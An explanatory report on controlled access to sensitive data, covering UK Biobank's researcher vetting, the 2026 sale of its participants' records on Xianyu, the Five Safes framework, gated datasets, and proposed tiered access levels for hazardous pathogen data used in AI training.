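An epidemiologist at a Portuguese university who wanted to use UK Biobank's data to study whether poor sleep leads to heart disease first had to register. UK Biobank asked for a CV or a link to her university web page, and for details of up to five peer-reviewed papers that named her. Staff checked her background, and software compared her name and the university's with sanctions lists. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the university also had to show a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country free of UK, US and EU sanctions.

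UK Biobank's short application form requires applicants to summarise their research, choose the data they need and describe any new variables the work would produce, according to its *Apply for access*. UK Biobank also asks about conflicts of interest and whether the results might be contentious. Applicants can add colleagues to the project only if those colleagues have also registered.

medConfidential (2026), a group that campaigns for medical privacy, points out that the public version of the form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025, while applications for NHS England's data can run to tens of pages. One question asked applicants to confirm that they intended to do health-related research, and the possible answers were "Yes" and "Not sure". A short form isn't necessarily a weak check, since staff also had the applicant's CV and research summary. But that question could only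 catch someone who volunteered a doubt.

Under UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022), its scientists applied the same test to universities and companies, in Britain and abroad. They asked whether a bona fide researcher would use the data for health-related research in the public interest. Reviewers considered whether the project was feasible and whether the applicant had suitable facilities for managing the data, but they left the statistical methods to the researcher. A project could be broad and didn't need a hypothesis, but it needed definable limits. An application to study "anything about everything" would fail.

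According to *UK Biobank*, a guide from the Yale School of Public Health, reviewers who had doubts about an application could return it for revision or recommend refusal. If they recommended refusal, the Access Sub-Committee of the biobank's board made the decision. It also considered unusual or contentious proposals in detail. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, also reviewed applications. The epidemiologist didn't need approval from a separate research ethics committee, because UK Biobank's own ethics approval covered her project.

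A successful application to UK Biobank took about 19 weeks as of April 2020, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020). UK Biobank hoped to reduce this to 12 weeks by the end of that year.

After approval, the university had 90 days to pay the fee and sign a Material Transfer Agreement (MTA), the contract that set the terms of use. The standard contract (UK Biobank, 2022) made the university responsible for everyone on the project. The epidemiologist signed only to confirm that she had read and understood it. Because the university would probably want biobank data again, that responsibility gave it a reason to supervise its staff. The university could use the data only for the approved project and could not share or sell it. If it broke either rule, UK Biobank could end the agreement immediately and require the university to return or destroy the data.

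The contract normally ran for three years. Each year the university had to report on the project, confirm that everyone with access had registered, and declare that it was complying with the contract. In *Your responsibilities as a researcher*, UK Biobank asked researchers to publish their findings within six months of finishing. They also had to return their results to the biobank for others to use. Staff compared papers and patents with the approved purpose and looked for authors who weren't on the project's list. When the contract ended, the university had to delete any data it had downloaded and confirm the deletion.

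Most checks after approval relied on what researchers chose to report. By 2026, about 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted the data, and even a signed confirmation doesn't prove deletion. Reviewing publications could catch a researcher who published work outside the approved topic, but not one who gave a friend a copy of the data.

### The Five Safes

UK Biobank describes its approach using the Five Safes, a framework that many holders of confidential data use to plan their controls. The framework grew out of a list of four safes that Britain's Office for National Statistics published in 2003. Our Future Health, a newer British health study, describes how it applies the framework in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*. Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds patients' genomes, inspects files before they leave its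 secure environment, which is a good example of an output check, or airlock.

| Safe | Question for the steward | A control in use |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Our Future Health's independent Access Board reviews every project |
| People | Can we trust these users? | UK Biobank checks researchers' backgrounds and screens them against sanctions lists |
| Data | Could a record identify someone? | UK Biobank gives a participant's location only to the nearest square kilometre, or a larger area where few people live |
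| Settings | Does the place of work prevent unauthorised use? | Our Future Health keeps the data in secure computing environments |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal someone's record? | Genomics England's airlock team must approve each file that a researcher wants to take out |

Making data safe involves more than deleting names. UK Biobank withholds rare occupations and blurs faces in brain scans. Its records still contain a great deal about each person, so the other controls matter.

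For its first twelve years, UK Biobank had much weaker controls on settings and outputs than those in the table. It controlled settings mainly through a contract that required researchers to keep their downloaded copies secure, and it controlled outputs by reviewing publications, by which time any leak would already have happened. Genomics England has had an airlock since it first opened its research environment.

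The Five Safes framework lists what to consider but sets no minimum, so an organisation can follow it with strong controls or weak ones. In *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), medConfidential complains that nobody independent had assessed whether UK Biobank satisfied the framework. UK Biobank explains that when it opened in 2012, the software behind today's secure environments wasn't available. That is a fair defence of its original rules, but a weaker one for the years after it had its own platform.

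### How UK Biobank's rules changed

UK Biobank opened to researchers in March 2012. Researchers had to specify a question, and they downloaded a dataset chosen to answer it. The procedures in UK Biobank (2011) included a preliminary application and a main one.

In 2016 and 2017, as participants' genetic data became available, the biobank began approving exploratory projects. Geneticists often scan the whole genome for links to a disease, so they can't say in advance which parts will matter. They could now download much broader datasets without a specific hypothesis. Applications from abroad rose substantially, particularly from the United States.

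Whole-genome sequences for 500,000 people take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), too much for most researchers to download. UK Biobank therefore hired a US software company to provide the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers could work on the sequences without downloading them. The platform opened to all approved researchers in September 2021, but they could still download most other UK Biobank data.

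In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all participant data, with a few exceptions, such as for researchers whose image analysis it couldn't yet support. By then the biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. About 3,000 of these were still running and could keep their copies until their contracts ended, the last of them in April 2027. The platform blocked direct downloads of participants' records, but researchers could still take out files of their own results without anyone inspecting them first.

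UK Biobank loosened its review of research purposes several years before it tightened control over where researchers could analyse the data. During those years, a researcher with a broad purpose could keep a copy of much of the data on a university's own computers. A steward who accepts vaguer purposes should strengthen the other controls at the same time.

### American committees and European permits

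The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares genetic data from many studies whose participants agreed to different uses. One group may have allowed any health research, and another only research on diabetes. NIH's data access committees, made up of government staff, check each request against the dataset's consent terms. An official at the researcher's institution must co-sign the request, and the researcher must renew the approval every year. In its *NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy and Proposed Revisions* (2025), NIH asked for comments on a plan to harmonise its requirements for protecting participants' data.

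A similar comparison could work for a training dataset built from sources with different licences. The steward could check a proposed use against each source's terms, which would show whether the use was permitted but not whether it was safe.

The European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data, takes the decision about access away from the organisation that holds the data. Each country must designate a health data access body to issue permits, and hospitals, biobanks and other holders must supply the data once a permit is issued. The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. Users must work in a secure processing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. A permit can last up to ten years. The law allows training AI systems as part of scientific research but forbids using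 the data for advertising or to set someone's insurance premium.

The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research use don't apply until March 2029, so there is no record yet of how well the permits work. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) argues that legal alignment is not enough and that institutions must remain accountable for what happens to data after they grant access. UK Biobank's difficulty in confirming deletions supports this. A public body may judge applications more independently than a biobank does, but it still has to find out what users do with the data afterwards.

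### Britain's 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the British government set out its expectations for the organisations it funds to hold human genomic data. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) covers how these organisations should decide on applications, how users should access the data under existing cyber and personnel security rules, and what to consider when an applicant is outside the UK. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) lists secure data environments, controls on international access, and protective measures based on the Five Safes as the main safeguards.

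The attention to foreign applicants departs from UK Biobank's earlier policy of applying the same test to applicants from every country once they had passed the sanctions check. A steward can learn something from a research team's location about which laws the team must obey and how easily anyone could enforce a contract against it, but much less about whether an individual researcher is honest. A steward who refused whole countries would turn away honest researchers too, and would still need an airlock for everyone else.

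### Which of the Five Safes suit AI training data?

A general-purpose model has no narrow purpose for a committee to review, because its developer wants it to write letters, explain tax law, fix software and do whatever else users ask. A committee could reasonably ask instead whether the developer plans to release the weights or how it will test the model for dangerous abilities. But most shared datasets have no such committee, and the developer's plans may change after it has the data.

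Project review is more practical for specialised data. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) describes four large datasets that NIH funded for use with AI. The project behind each dataset set its own criteria for who could access and download the data. A committee can judge a proposal to train a model that detects eye disease much as it judges any other medical study.

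Vetting applicants works best for data that isn't available elsewhere. If the steward of a web dataset refused a malicious developer, the developer could download much of the same text from Common Crawl. A rule that applicants must have published research would mostly exclude students, hobbyists and small companies.

Keeping a list of users, as biobanks do, would let even a public dataset's steward warn them quickly. When UK Biobank suspended its platform in April 2026, it emailed 28,582 researchers roughly 90 minutes after starting the shutdown.

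Prose is harder to de-identify than a table. A biobank can replace an exact location with a larger area, but a blog post about a divorce may identify the couple to their neighbours even after software has removed the names and email addresses. De-identification also does not make the content safe for a model to learn from, so a steward has to rely on provenance records and screening for that.

A secure environment makes little sense for text that anyone can find on the web, and it would need enough chips for pretraining. It is more realistic for fine-tuning a model on private material, such as hospital notes or a newspaper's archive, because the dataset is smaller and training takes much less computing power.

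A trained model is difficult to check for individual records before it is released. An inspector can read a table of disease rates and see whether it contains any. UK Biobank advises researchers to round or suppress very small counts in published results, since a count of one or two might point to a particular person. No such rule exists for a model's billions of weights, which a person can't read. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. Output checks for models would therefore have to include attempts to extract records, and a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the model had memorised nothing.

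None of the Five Safes covers who can add data, so a dataset that met all five could still contain poisoned data. Biobanks offer a partial example of how to control this. When researchers return results to UK Biobank for others to use, the new data comes from people the biobank knows and has under contract. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* also describes planned controls on uploads to the biobank's platform from untrusted sources. The steward of a text dataset could require registration from anyone who submits a correction or a new collection, but not from everyone whose writing a crawler picks up.

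### What gated datasets check

The closest thing to access review on a public hosting platform is a gated dataset, which users must ask to download. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains how a publisher can turn on these requests. By default, the platform approves requests automatically, so anyone with an account gets the files as soon as they agree to share their username and email address with the publisher, without any review of who they are or why they want the data.

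The publisher can instead approve requests by hand and add questions, such as the applicant's company, country and intended use. The form can also include a checkbox for promising to use the data only for non-commercial purposes. The publisher decides how carefully to check the answers. A small research team may not have time to investigate thousands of applicants, and a false answer has no consequences for the applicant unless someone looks into it.

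Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not to organisations. A publisher who, like UK Biobank, wants employers to take responsibility for their staff has to arrange a separate contract. The publisher can block a user from further downloads at any time, but this doesn't remove any copy the user already has.

Publishers can also download a list of everyone who has requested access, with names, email addresses and request times. For a public text dataset, this list may be the most valuable part of requiring access requests, because it lets the steward warn users while keeping the dataset almost as open. Warnings would not reach people who signed up with a throwaway address or got the data from someone else's copy.

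## How approved access failed at UK Biobank

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, probably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its participants' records on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Nine days later UK Biobank shut all researchers out of its platform, and a minister told the House of Commons about an "unacceptable abuse" of the charity's data, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026) records.

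UK Biobank's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report in June. The report is the fullest public account and is frank about many of the failures, but the committee wasn't independent. Its members included the chair of the board's access committee, and its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, one of the executives it interviewed.

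### Tracing the data to projects

Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers in the first three days. Most listings offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three seemed to offer individual participants' records.

One of these listings advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes from their health records. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots, which analysts traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale.

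The listing later linked to Tongji Hospital gave too little detail to trace, so a company that monitors the internet for UK Biobank obtained a sample of the data. The lead researcher at Tongji said that a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing showed participant numbers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Beijing researcher contacted the seller, looked at the dataset on offer and said it wasn't the one the project had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed and traced it to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing numbers got into the listing. UK Biobank banned both hospitals in the Beijing project, though it may reconsider when the investigation ends.

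Analysts could do this because UK Biobank gives each project its own set of participant numbers. The same woman might be 1048213 in one project and 5530926 in another, and only UK Biobank can connect the two. The separate numbers are mainly meant to stop research teams from combining their data without permission, but they also mean that a few rows in a screenshot can be enough to show which project received the data.

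The fingerprint identifies a project, not a person, and a project can involve several institutions. A careful seller could also delete the numbers, leaving analysts to rely on the records themselves, which many projects share. In late April a second anonymous informant accused a Chinese data-training company of using UK Biobank records and supplied a sample, but analysts couldn't conclusively link it to any project. They did trace a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

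The steward of a gated text dataset could borrow the idea by adding a few unique, harmless sentences to each recipient's copy. This would help identify who leaked the data, but not who poisoned it. Two recipients could find the sentences by comparing their copies, and the steward would have to publish a separate hash for every copy. The method might still be worthwhile for a small, sensitive collection.

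### How records left the platform as results

The platform blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank supplied, but not of files that researchers had made themselves. According to the committee, the sellers altered the data and then exported it. The report doesn't give the exact steps, but the weakness is easy to see:

1. A user opens a table of participants' records on the platform.
2. The user changes it, for example by keeping some of the columns and saving them as a new file.
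3. The platform treats the new file as the user's own analysis.
4. The user downloads it, and nobody looks inside.

The block applied to particular files but not to the information in them. Researchers had promised not to disguise records as results, and their compulsory training covered this rule, but no software or person checked whether they followed it.

UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until a check was in place, but it continued to offer hospital diagnoses and questionnaire answers without one. In March 2026, a month before the tip, medConfidential described the platform as "seemingly without output checking".

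In a later commentary, medConfidential (2026) goes further, saying that the platform had a working function for downloading all the data. UK Biobank's defenders reply that a full download would have cost £1.5 million, but medConfidential points out that this price includes every raw genome sequence and image. It estimates that the health records, questionnaires and genetic summaries would have cost about as much as a pint of beer. The committee describes the technical block more favourably to UK Biobank, but the block didn't stop people from exporting records.

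### Why a manual check needed 80 people

Genomics England has people approve each file that leaves its research environment. UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time staff to do the same, because so many researchers use its platform.

The estimate is plausible. If 80 people each checked 20 files a day for 220 days a year, they would check 352,000 files a year, or about 12 for each of the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform. A geneticist who runs the same analysis on a dozen diseases could produce that many files in a day.

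Some files are also hard to judge. A checker can quickly approve a small table of disease rates, but a scan of the whole genome can produce a file with millions of lines, one per genetic variant. That file may be legitimate, while a much shorter one may contain people's medical histories under misleading column names.

UK Biobank therefore decided to build an automated system that will hold outgoing files and use AI to decide which can leave and which need a human reviewer. Work on the specification began in March 2025, and UK Biobank invited bids in February 2026. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, expected the system around the end of 2026, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The committee's report gives early 2027 in some places and the second quarter of 2027 in others.

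But UK Biobank had cheaper options than 80 staff. For instance, it could have searched outgoing files for participant numbers and held back any file that contained a long list of them. It already had software for a similar job. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026), sent to participants in March, described automated tools that searched public code sites every day for participant data. A seller who knew about such a search could have removed or scrambled the numbers, but the screenshot from the Beijing project suggests that at least one seller had done neither.

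A manual or automated output check would make it much harder to take half a million records from UK Biobank at once. A determined user could still photograph a screen, or hide records in a file that looks like ordinary results. The committee was therefore too confident when it wrote that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once UK Biobank has a check.

### What the investigators could not verify

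UK Biobank learned of the sales by luck, through a tip. The committee's outside risk expert concluded that it might otherwise never have found out. UK Biobank had tools for detecting participant data in public places, but they hadn't flagged any of the listings. The company that runs the platform checked for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, only after the event.

The hospitals supplied the explanations involving borrowed logins, and UK Biobank had little opportunity to check them. A hospital has a reason to blame a junior person who was never on the project. The explanations may be true, but they don't establish whether the registered researchers shared their logins deliberately. The platform has added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This protects well against stolen passwords, but a researcher can share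 the code too.

UK Biobank also relied on the hospitals' word that they had deleted the data. It didn't know who the sellers were working for, if anyone, or who would benefit. It had received activity logs going back to mid-2024, but they were very large and possibly incomplete, so the committee couldn't say how many other people had exported records the same way.

The committee believed that nobody had bought data through the three listings. This is hard to verify from outside because Xianyu only hosts the advertisement, and the seller delivers the files by other means. Delivery evidently worked, since UK Biobank's contractor obtained participants' records linked to one of the listings.

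### Copies that no airlock can reach

An airlock on the platform does not protect data that researchers downloaded before mid-2024. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download it, about 700 with expired contracts had not confirmed deletion, and about 200 had exemptions from the 2024 restriction. These groups may overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The committee also thought some institutions might have broken the rules by taking participants' records off the platform, but it did not know how many.

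The Second Xiangya project was several years old and had downloaded data before the change. A perfect output check would have blocked the route that the postgraduate reportedly used, but the hospital would still have had its older copy.

Many leaks from such copies were accidents. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind a paper so that others can check the method. Researchers usually upload it to a public site such as GitHub. If the folder also contains a data file, or the code includes a printed sample of the records, that data goes online too. Other people and archives can copy it before anyone notices.

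UK Biobank first found participant data on a code site in 2022. Collins wrote that the organisation had since introduced compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication, and the daily searches. But according to medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), UK Biobank had no effective way to contact the people who had posted the data and had resorted to sending legal takedown requests to the sites.

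There is no agreed count of these leaks. Collins said they involved a "small proportion" of researchers. medConfidential says it knows of hundreds, and that UK Biobank has privately admitted to more than 500 others. medConfidential also complains that the committee ignored Yale University, which the minister had named in Parliament for breaking the rules. It says that case came to light because students on a 2024 course had posted their work on GitHub.

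A researcher who works only on the platform has no data file to upload by accident, so moving researchers there should help more than another training course. The committee reached the same conclusion. The platform would still need an output check to stop someone from exporting a file of records and publishing it with the code.

### Could someone identify a participant?

The Guardian reported on the code-site leaks on 14 March 2026, a month before the tip. A participant volunteered some details about her health, and the newspaper used them to find her record in the leaked data.

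Collins replied that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because the participant had supplied the information herself. UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers before it releases any data. He said there was no evidence that anyone had identified a participant against their will in 14 years, and that doing so would require specific matching information from another source.

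That is true, but family members, colleagues and neighbours often have such information. The European's *UK Biobank and the great British data gamble* reports that the data for sale included sex, month and year of birth, assessment centre and dates of attendance. UK Biobank had 22 assessment centres and recruited people aged 40 to 69, which gives roughly 400 possible months of birth.

400 months × 2 sexes × 22 centres = 17,600 combinations

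Of the 500,000 participants, about 28 share each combination on average. Someone who also knows which day a colleague took off to attend could often narrow the group down to one person and read that person's diagnoses and answers about mental health.

medConfidential adds that members of the House of Lords have said in debate that they are participants, and that some of them have unusual medical events described on their Wikipedia pages. It also argues that an AI model can now easily write code to match a person's "anonymous" protein measurements to their genome. This would identify the person only if someone already held the genome under a name. The committee made the same point about leaked genetic sequences and considered the risk relatively small in practice.

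The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a person who had identified a participant would have little reason to tell UK Biobank. The committee considered re-identification unlikely, but wrote that research on the subject suffers from "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". It asked for new work that takes current AI models into account. Until someone does that work, UK Biobank can reasonably call re-identification difficult but can't say how likely it is.

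### Nine recommendations

The committee made nine recommendations, all of which the board accepted:

1. Report an incident to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours. The full board had learned of the listings a week after the tip.
2. Become able to contact every participant on the same day. The emails and letters about the incident went out between 28 April and 7 May, after many participants had seen the news.
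3. Have outsiders review the security of UK Biobank's own systems, although hacking played no part in the incident.
4. Review the whole access procedure, including tougher penalties for researchers.
5. Create a security team that looks for misuse.
6. Get downloaded copies deleted, and audit the deletions. The contract already allowed such audits.
7. Introduce an output check, manual at first and later automated, and consider controls on what users upload.
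8. Commission research on the risk of re-identification.
9. Decide how much risk of exposure the board is willing to accept.

Few participants responded by withdrawing. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed it. Earlier news stories about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals. These numbers don't measure trust very well, since a participant can be angry and still want the research to continue.

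### A closure that kept getting longer

UK Biobank first told researchers that it expected to reopen the platform in early May. The closure had interrupted their analyses, and some warned that they would miss deadlines for theses, conferences and funded projects. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, Collins, the chief executive, promised not to charge them for the interrupted work or for storage during the closure.

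UK Biobank next planned to reopen in phases from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that they wouldn't be able to download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and the automated check by early 2027. All projects would get an extra six months. To regain access, institutions would have to complete their training, annual reports and data deletions, which finally gave those that hadn't confirmed deletion a strong reason to do so.

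The platform did not reopen in September. UK Biobank had made that date conditional on outside experts finding the platform secure and on approval from the public bodies that supply health records. According to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), by the Chinese news organisation Caixin, Collins announced on 22 October that a cybersecurity firm had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements. On 13 November, Caixin reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies.

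By the end of November, institutions were preparing for researchers to return. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited users to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they could export from the platform. Services will remain limited after existing projects resume. UK Biobank stopped accepting applications for new projects and hoped to start again in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027, and UK Biobank has said it won't release newly linked health records, including those from family doctors, until the new security measures are in place.

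The closure stopped further exports from the platform within hours, which the publisher of a freely downloadable dataset could not do, but it was badly targeted. It shut out thousands of honest researchers for more than six months, while teams with older downloaded copies could presumably continue working, even though UK Biobank had much less control over those copies. If UK Biobank had been able to tell which files contained participants' records, it might have blocked exports and left the analysis tools running.

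### When the stated purpose is the problem

The sellers broke the rules after UK Biobank had approved the projects. Critics also argue that it approved some projects it should have refused.

medConfidential describes one approved applicant whose company had two employees and a registered office in a Californian house. The company's website advertised AI services to industries including finance and insurance, and listed offices in "Edinburg" and "Maimi". None of this shows that the company misused any data, and a two-person company can do good research. But anyone who had looked at the website would have had reason to ask more questions, and medConfidential doubts that anyone did.

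The most serious allegation, made by medConfidential, is that UK Biobank gave data to a project run by eugenicists, whose company was registered in Wyoming, where the public can't see who owns it. Eugenics is the idea of improving a population by controlling which people have children or which embryos are born. It overlaps with race science, which claims that races differ innately in traits such as intelligence. The allegation is disputed, and by medConfidential's own account, Collins has not accepted it.

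medConfidential also objects to the use of UK Biobank data to validate a method of screening embryos for IQ, and says that UK Biobank considers the work acceptable. This is a different kind of problem from a hidden owner. Better background checks can expose an applicant who lies, but they can't settle whether embryo screening is health research in the public interest. UK Biobank could at least publish its reasons for approving contentious projects, so that participants could judge them. It has sometimes published less than usual. medConfidential says that it stopped listing new projects from July 2024 until mid-2025, while continuing to approve them.

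Press reports have described similar misuse in the United States, where people used children's genetic data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study for race science. NIH, which funds the study, can refuse a request that openly proposes race science, but it can't tell from the form whether an applicant with an acceptable proposal intends to write about something else.

Publication checks can catch this if the researchers publish under their own names, but by then they have the data and the paper is public. The steward can cut off their access and complain to their employer. A complaint matters most to a researcher with a job to lose, so it is a weak threat to someone who works through a private company.

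### Which control would have made the difference?

| Control | Would a stricter version have prevented the three listings? |
|---|---|
| Vetting | Probably not in the two cases with borrowed logins, because the reported sellers had never applied for access |
| Contract | No: it already banned sharing and selling the data |
| Technical control | Probably, if an output check had recognised participants' records |
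| Monitoring | Only if someone had acted on an unusual export before the seller passed the data on |
| Enforcement | Possibly: regular audits and earlier bans might have made institutions supervise their staff more closely |

The missing output check was the most important failure, followed by weak enforcement. For more than a decade UK Biobank asked institutions to delete data, but hundreds never confirmed that they had, and they faced little consequence until the closure. The contract gave UK Biobank clear grounds to ban hospitals and demand deletion afterwards, but it doesn't stop a person who is willing to sell data under a colleague's login.

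Stricter rules on nationality would have been a poor remedy. The tip that exposed the sales probably came from a researcher in China, and a ban on Chinese institutions would not have stopped researchers elsewhere from posting data on GitHub. Inoue also argues that international collaboration was not itself the problem.

All these controls concern data leaving the platform. The committee gave much less attention to what users upload, though it asked UK Biobank to include uploads in the design of the automated airlock. Upload controls would be more relevant than export controls to the steward of an AI training dataset, since poisoning depends on getting data in.

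## Limiting access to the most hazardous data

Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict data on dangerous viruses because a model trained on the results of virus experiments might help someone design a worse virus. The aim is to protect the public, whereas UK Biobank restricts its data to protect its participants. The researchers would leave nearly all other biological data open.

The most detailed proposal is a scale of five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed it in *Science* in February 2026, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia. Their technical paper on securing pathogen data defines the levels and recommends controls for each. The restrictions would apply only to new data.

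### What each level covers

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below (this covers nearly all biological data) | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive outside the body or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
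| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with an approved purpose |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who have passed a further screening |

The names are modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond. A laboratory with the strictest physical precautions may produce data that anyone can access.

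The higher levels consist mostly of functional data, which links a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that controls on this data are practical because it takes a laboratory, money and expertise to produce, so it has few sources. By contrast, academics usually publish their biological models openly and would resist restrictions on them. She guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. Nobody keeps a full inventory of such data, especially not of what private companies hold.

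The scale assumes that a model can't predict a virus's behaviour from its sequence alone. Several models can already do this in part, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if such models became good enough.

### Who would classify the data

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how mutations in a human virus affect whether antibodies recognise it. Under the proposal, the process would go like this:

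1. Before collecting any data, the lead researcher chooses a level, ideally with a simple official tool.
2. A committee at the university or in the region reviews the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The most worrying kinds of experiment go to a national board.
3. A researcher who disagrees with the decision can appeal to an independent body.
4. The laboratory stores the data under the controls for its level, and other scientists apply to use it.

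The national board would be a new, independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would write the rules, decide which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level, and review those decisions regularly. Officials would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. The rules would also cover private companies, unlike many American biosafety rules, which apply only to institutions with government funding.

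The deadlines and appeals are a response to complaints about the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible.

The example is hard to classify, though. The data probably belongs at BDL-3, but part of it may belong at BDL-4 if some of the mutated viruses escape antibodies better than the natural strain. The researcher has to choose a level before the experiment has shown whether any of them do. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American rules for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, yet their own definitions use nearly the same words. They expect the board to replace these definitions with objective criteria, which may be the hardest part of its job.

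### The technical controls

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. From BDL-1 upwards, the steward would log who used the data, and software would look for odd behaviour, such as a sudden jump in downloads or a login from an unexpected country. The software needs a good picture of normal use to avoid constant false alarms, and Bloomfield and colleagues say nobody has one yet.

Rate limits, another BDL-1 measure, cap how much data a user can retrieve in a given time. They suit a biologist who looks up a few proteins a day. But training a model usually requires the whole dataset, so the steward would have to raise the cap for the users the proposal is meant to guard against.

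At BDL-2, users would need a physical security key to log in, which is harder to lend than a password. The steward would also hide a watermark in each copy of the data so that a leak could be traced to its source. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can be spelled several ways in DNA, so a steward can vary the spelling between copies without changing the protein. Editing may remove the watermark, however, and a model trained on the DNA would also learn the altered spellings.

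BDL-3 adds decoys, fake records that no honest project should need, such as a protein that could never fold. Opening one triggers an alert. This works when people look up individual records, but a developer who trains on the full dataset would open every decoy, and the model would learn from false data. The steward would have to remove the decoys before training.

Data at BDL-3 and BDL-4 would stay in a secure environment. Output checks would cover dangerous sequences as well as personal information, and developers could not export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. This ban avoids the need to inspect billions of numbers for memorised records, but the environment must then also provide the chips to train and run the model. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories can use. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect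 Against Biological Threats* suggests the US national laboratories, which already have supercomputers and secure data systems. Pannu would rather have universities or companies build the platforms to government standards, because researchers have disliked some of the government-run ones.

Some of the recommended controls aren't ready. Confidential computing, for example, uses special hardware to hide data even from the platform's administrators, but keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible. Given UK Biobank's experience with its missing output check, a steward should have the essential controls working before the first user logs in.

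Controls on data also need to apply to the models trained on it. Pannu says developers should not publish a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a review of risks and benefits whenever a developer plans to train on sensitive biological data. The University of Virginia commentary also describes a separate proposal from the biosecurity group NTI | bio to set four risk levels for the AI tools themselves.

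### What biological models lose without viral data

Restricting data makes sense only if models need it. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, trained versions with and without viral proteins, and the version without them did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. Evo 2, the DNA model mentioned earlier, did about as well as chance on some tasks involving human viruses, according to Pannu, who worked on it. But its developers didn't train an unfiltered version, so the effect of the exclusion is uncertain.

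*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without viral data at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. Between the smallest model and the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral training data and by only 0.071 without it. On other proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23. Withholding the data therefore had a larger effect on viral proteins as models grew, and almost no effect on other proteins.

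The effect was uneven across virus families, however. In the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a drop in scores on this test only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Scores for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Language models learn about viruses from papers and web pages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing such text would keep a model from learning information related to biological weapons. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

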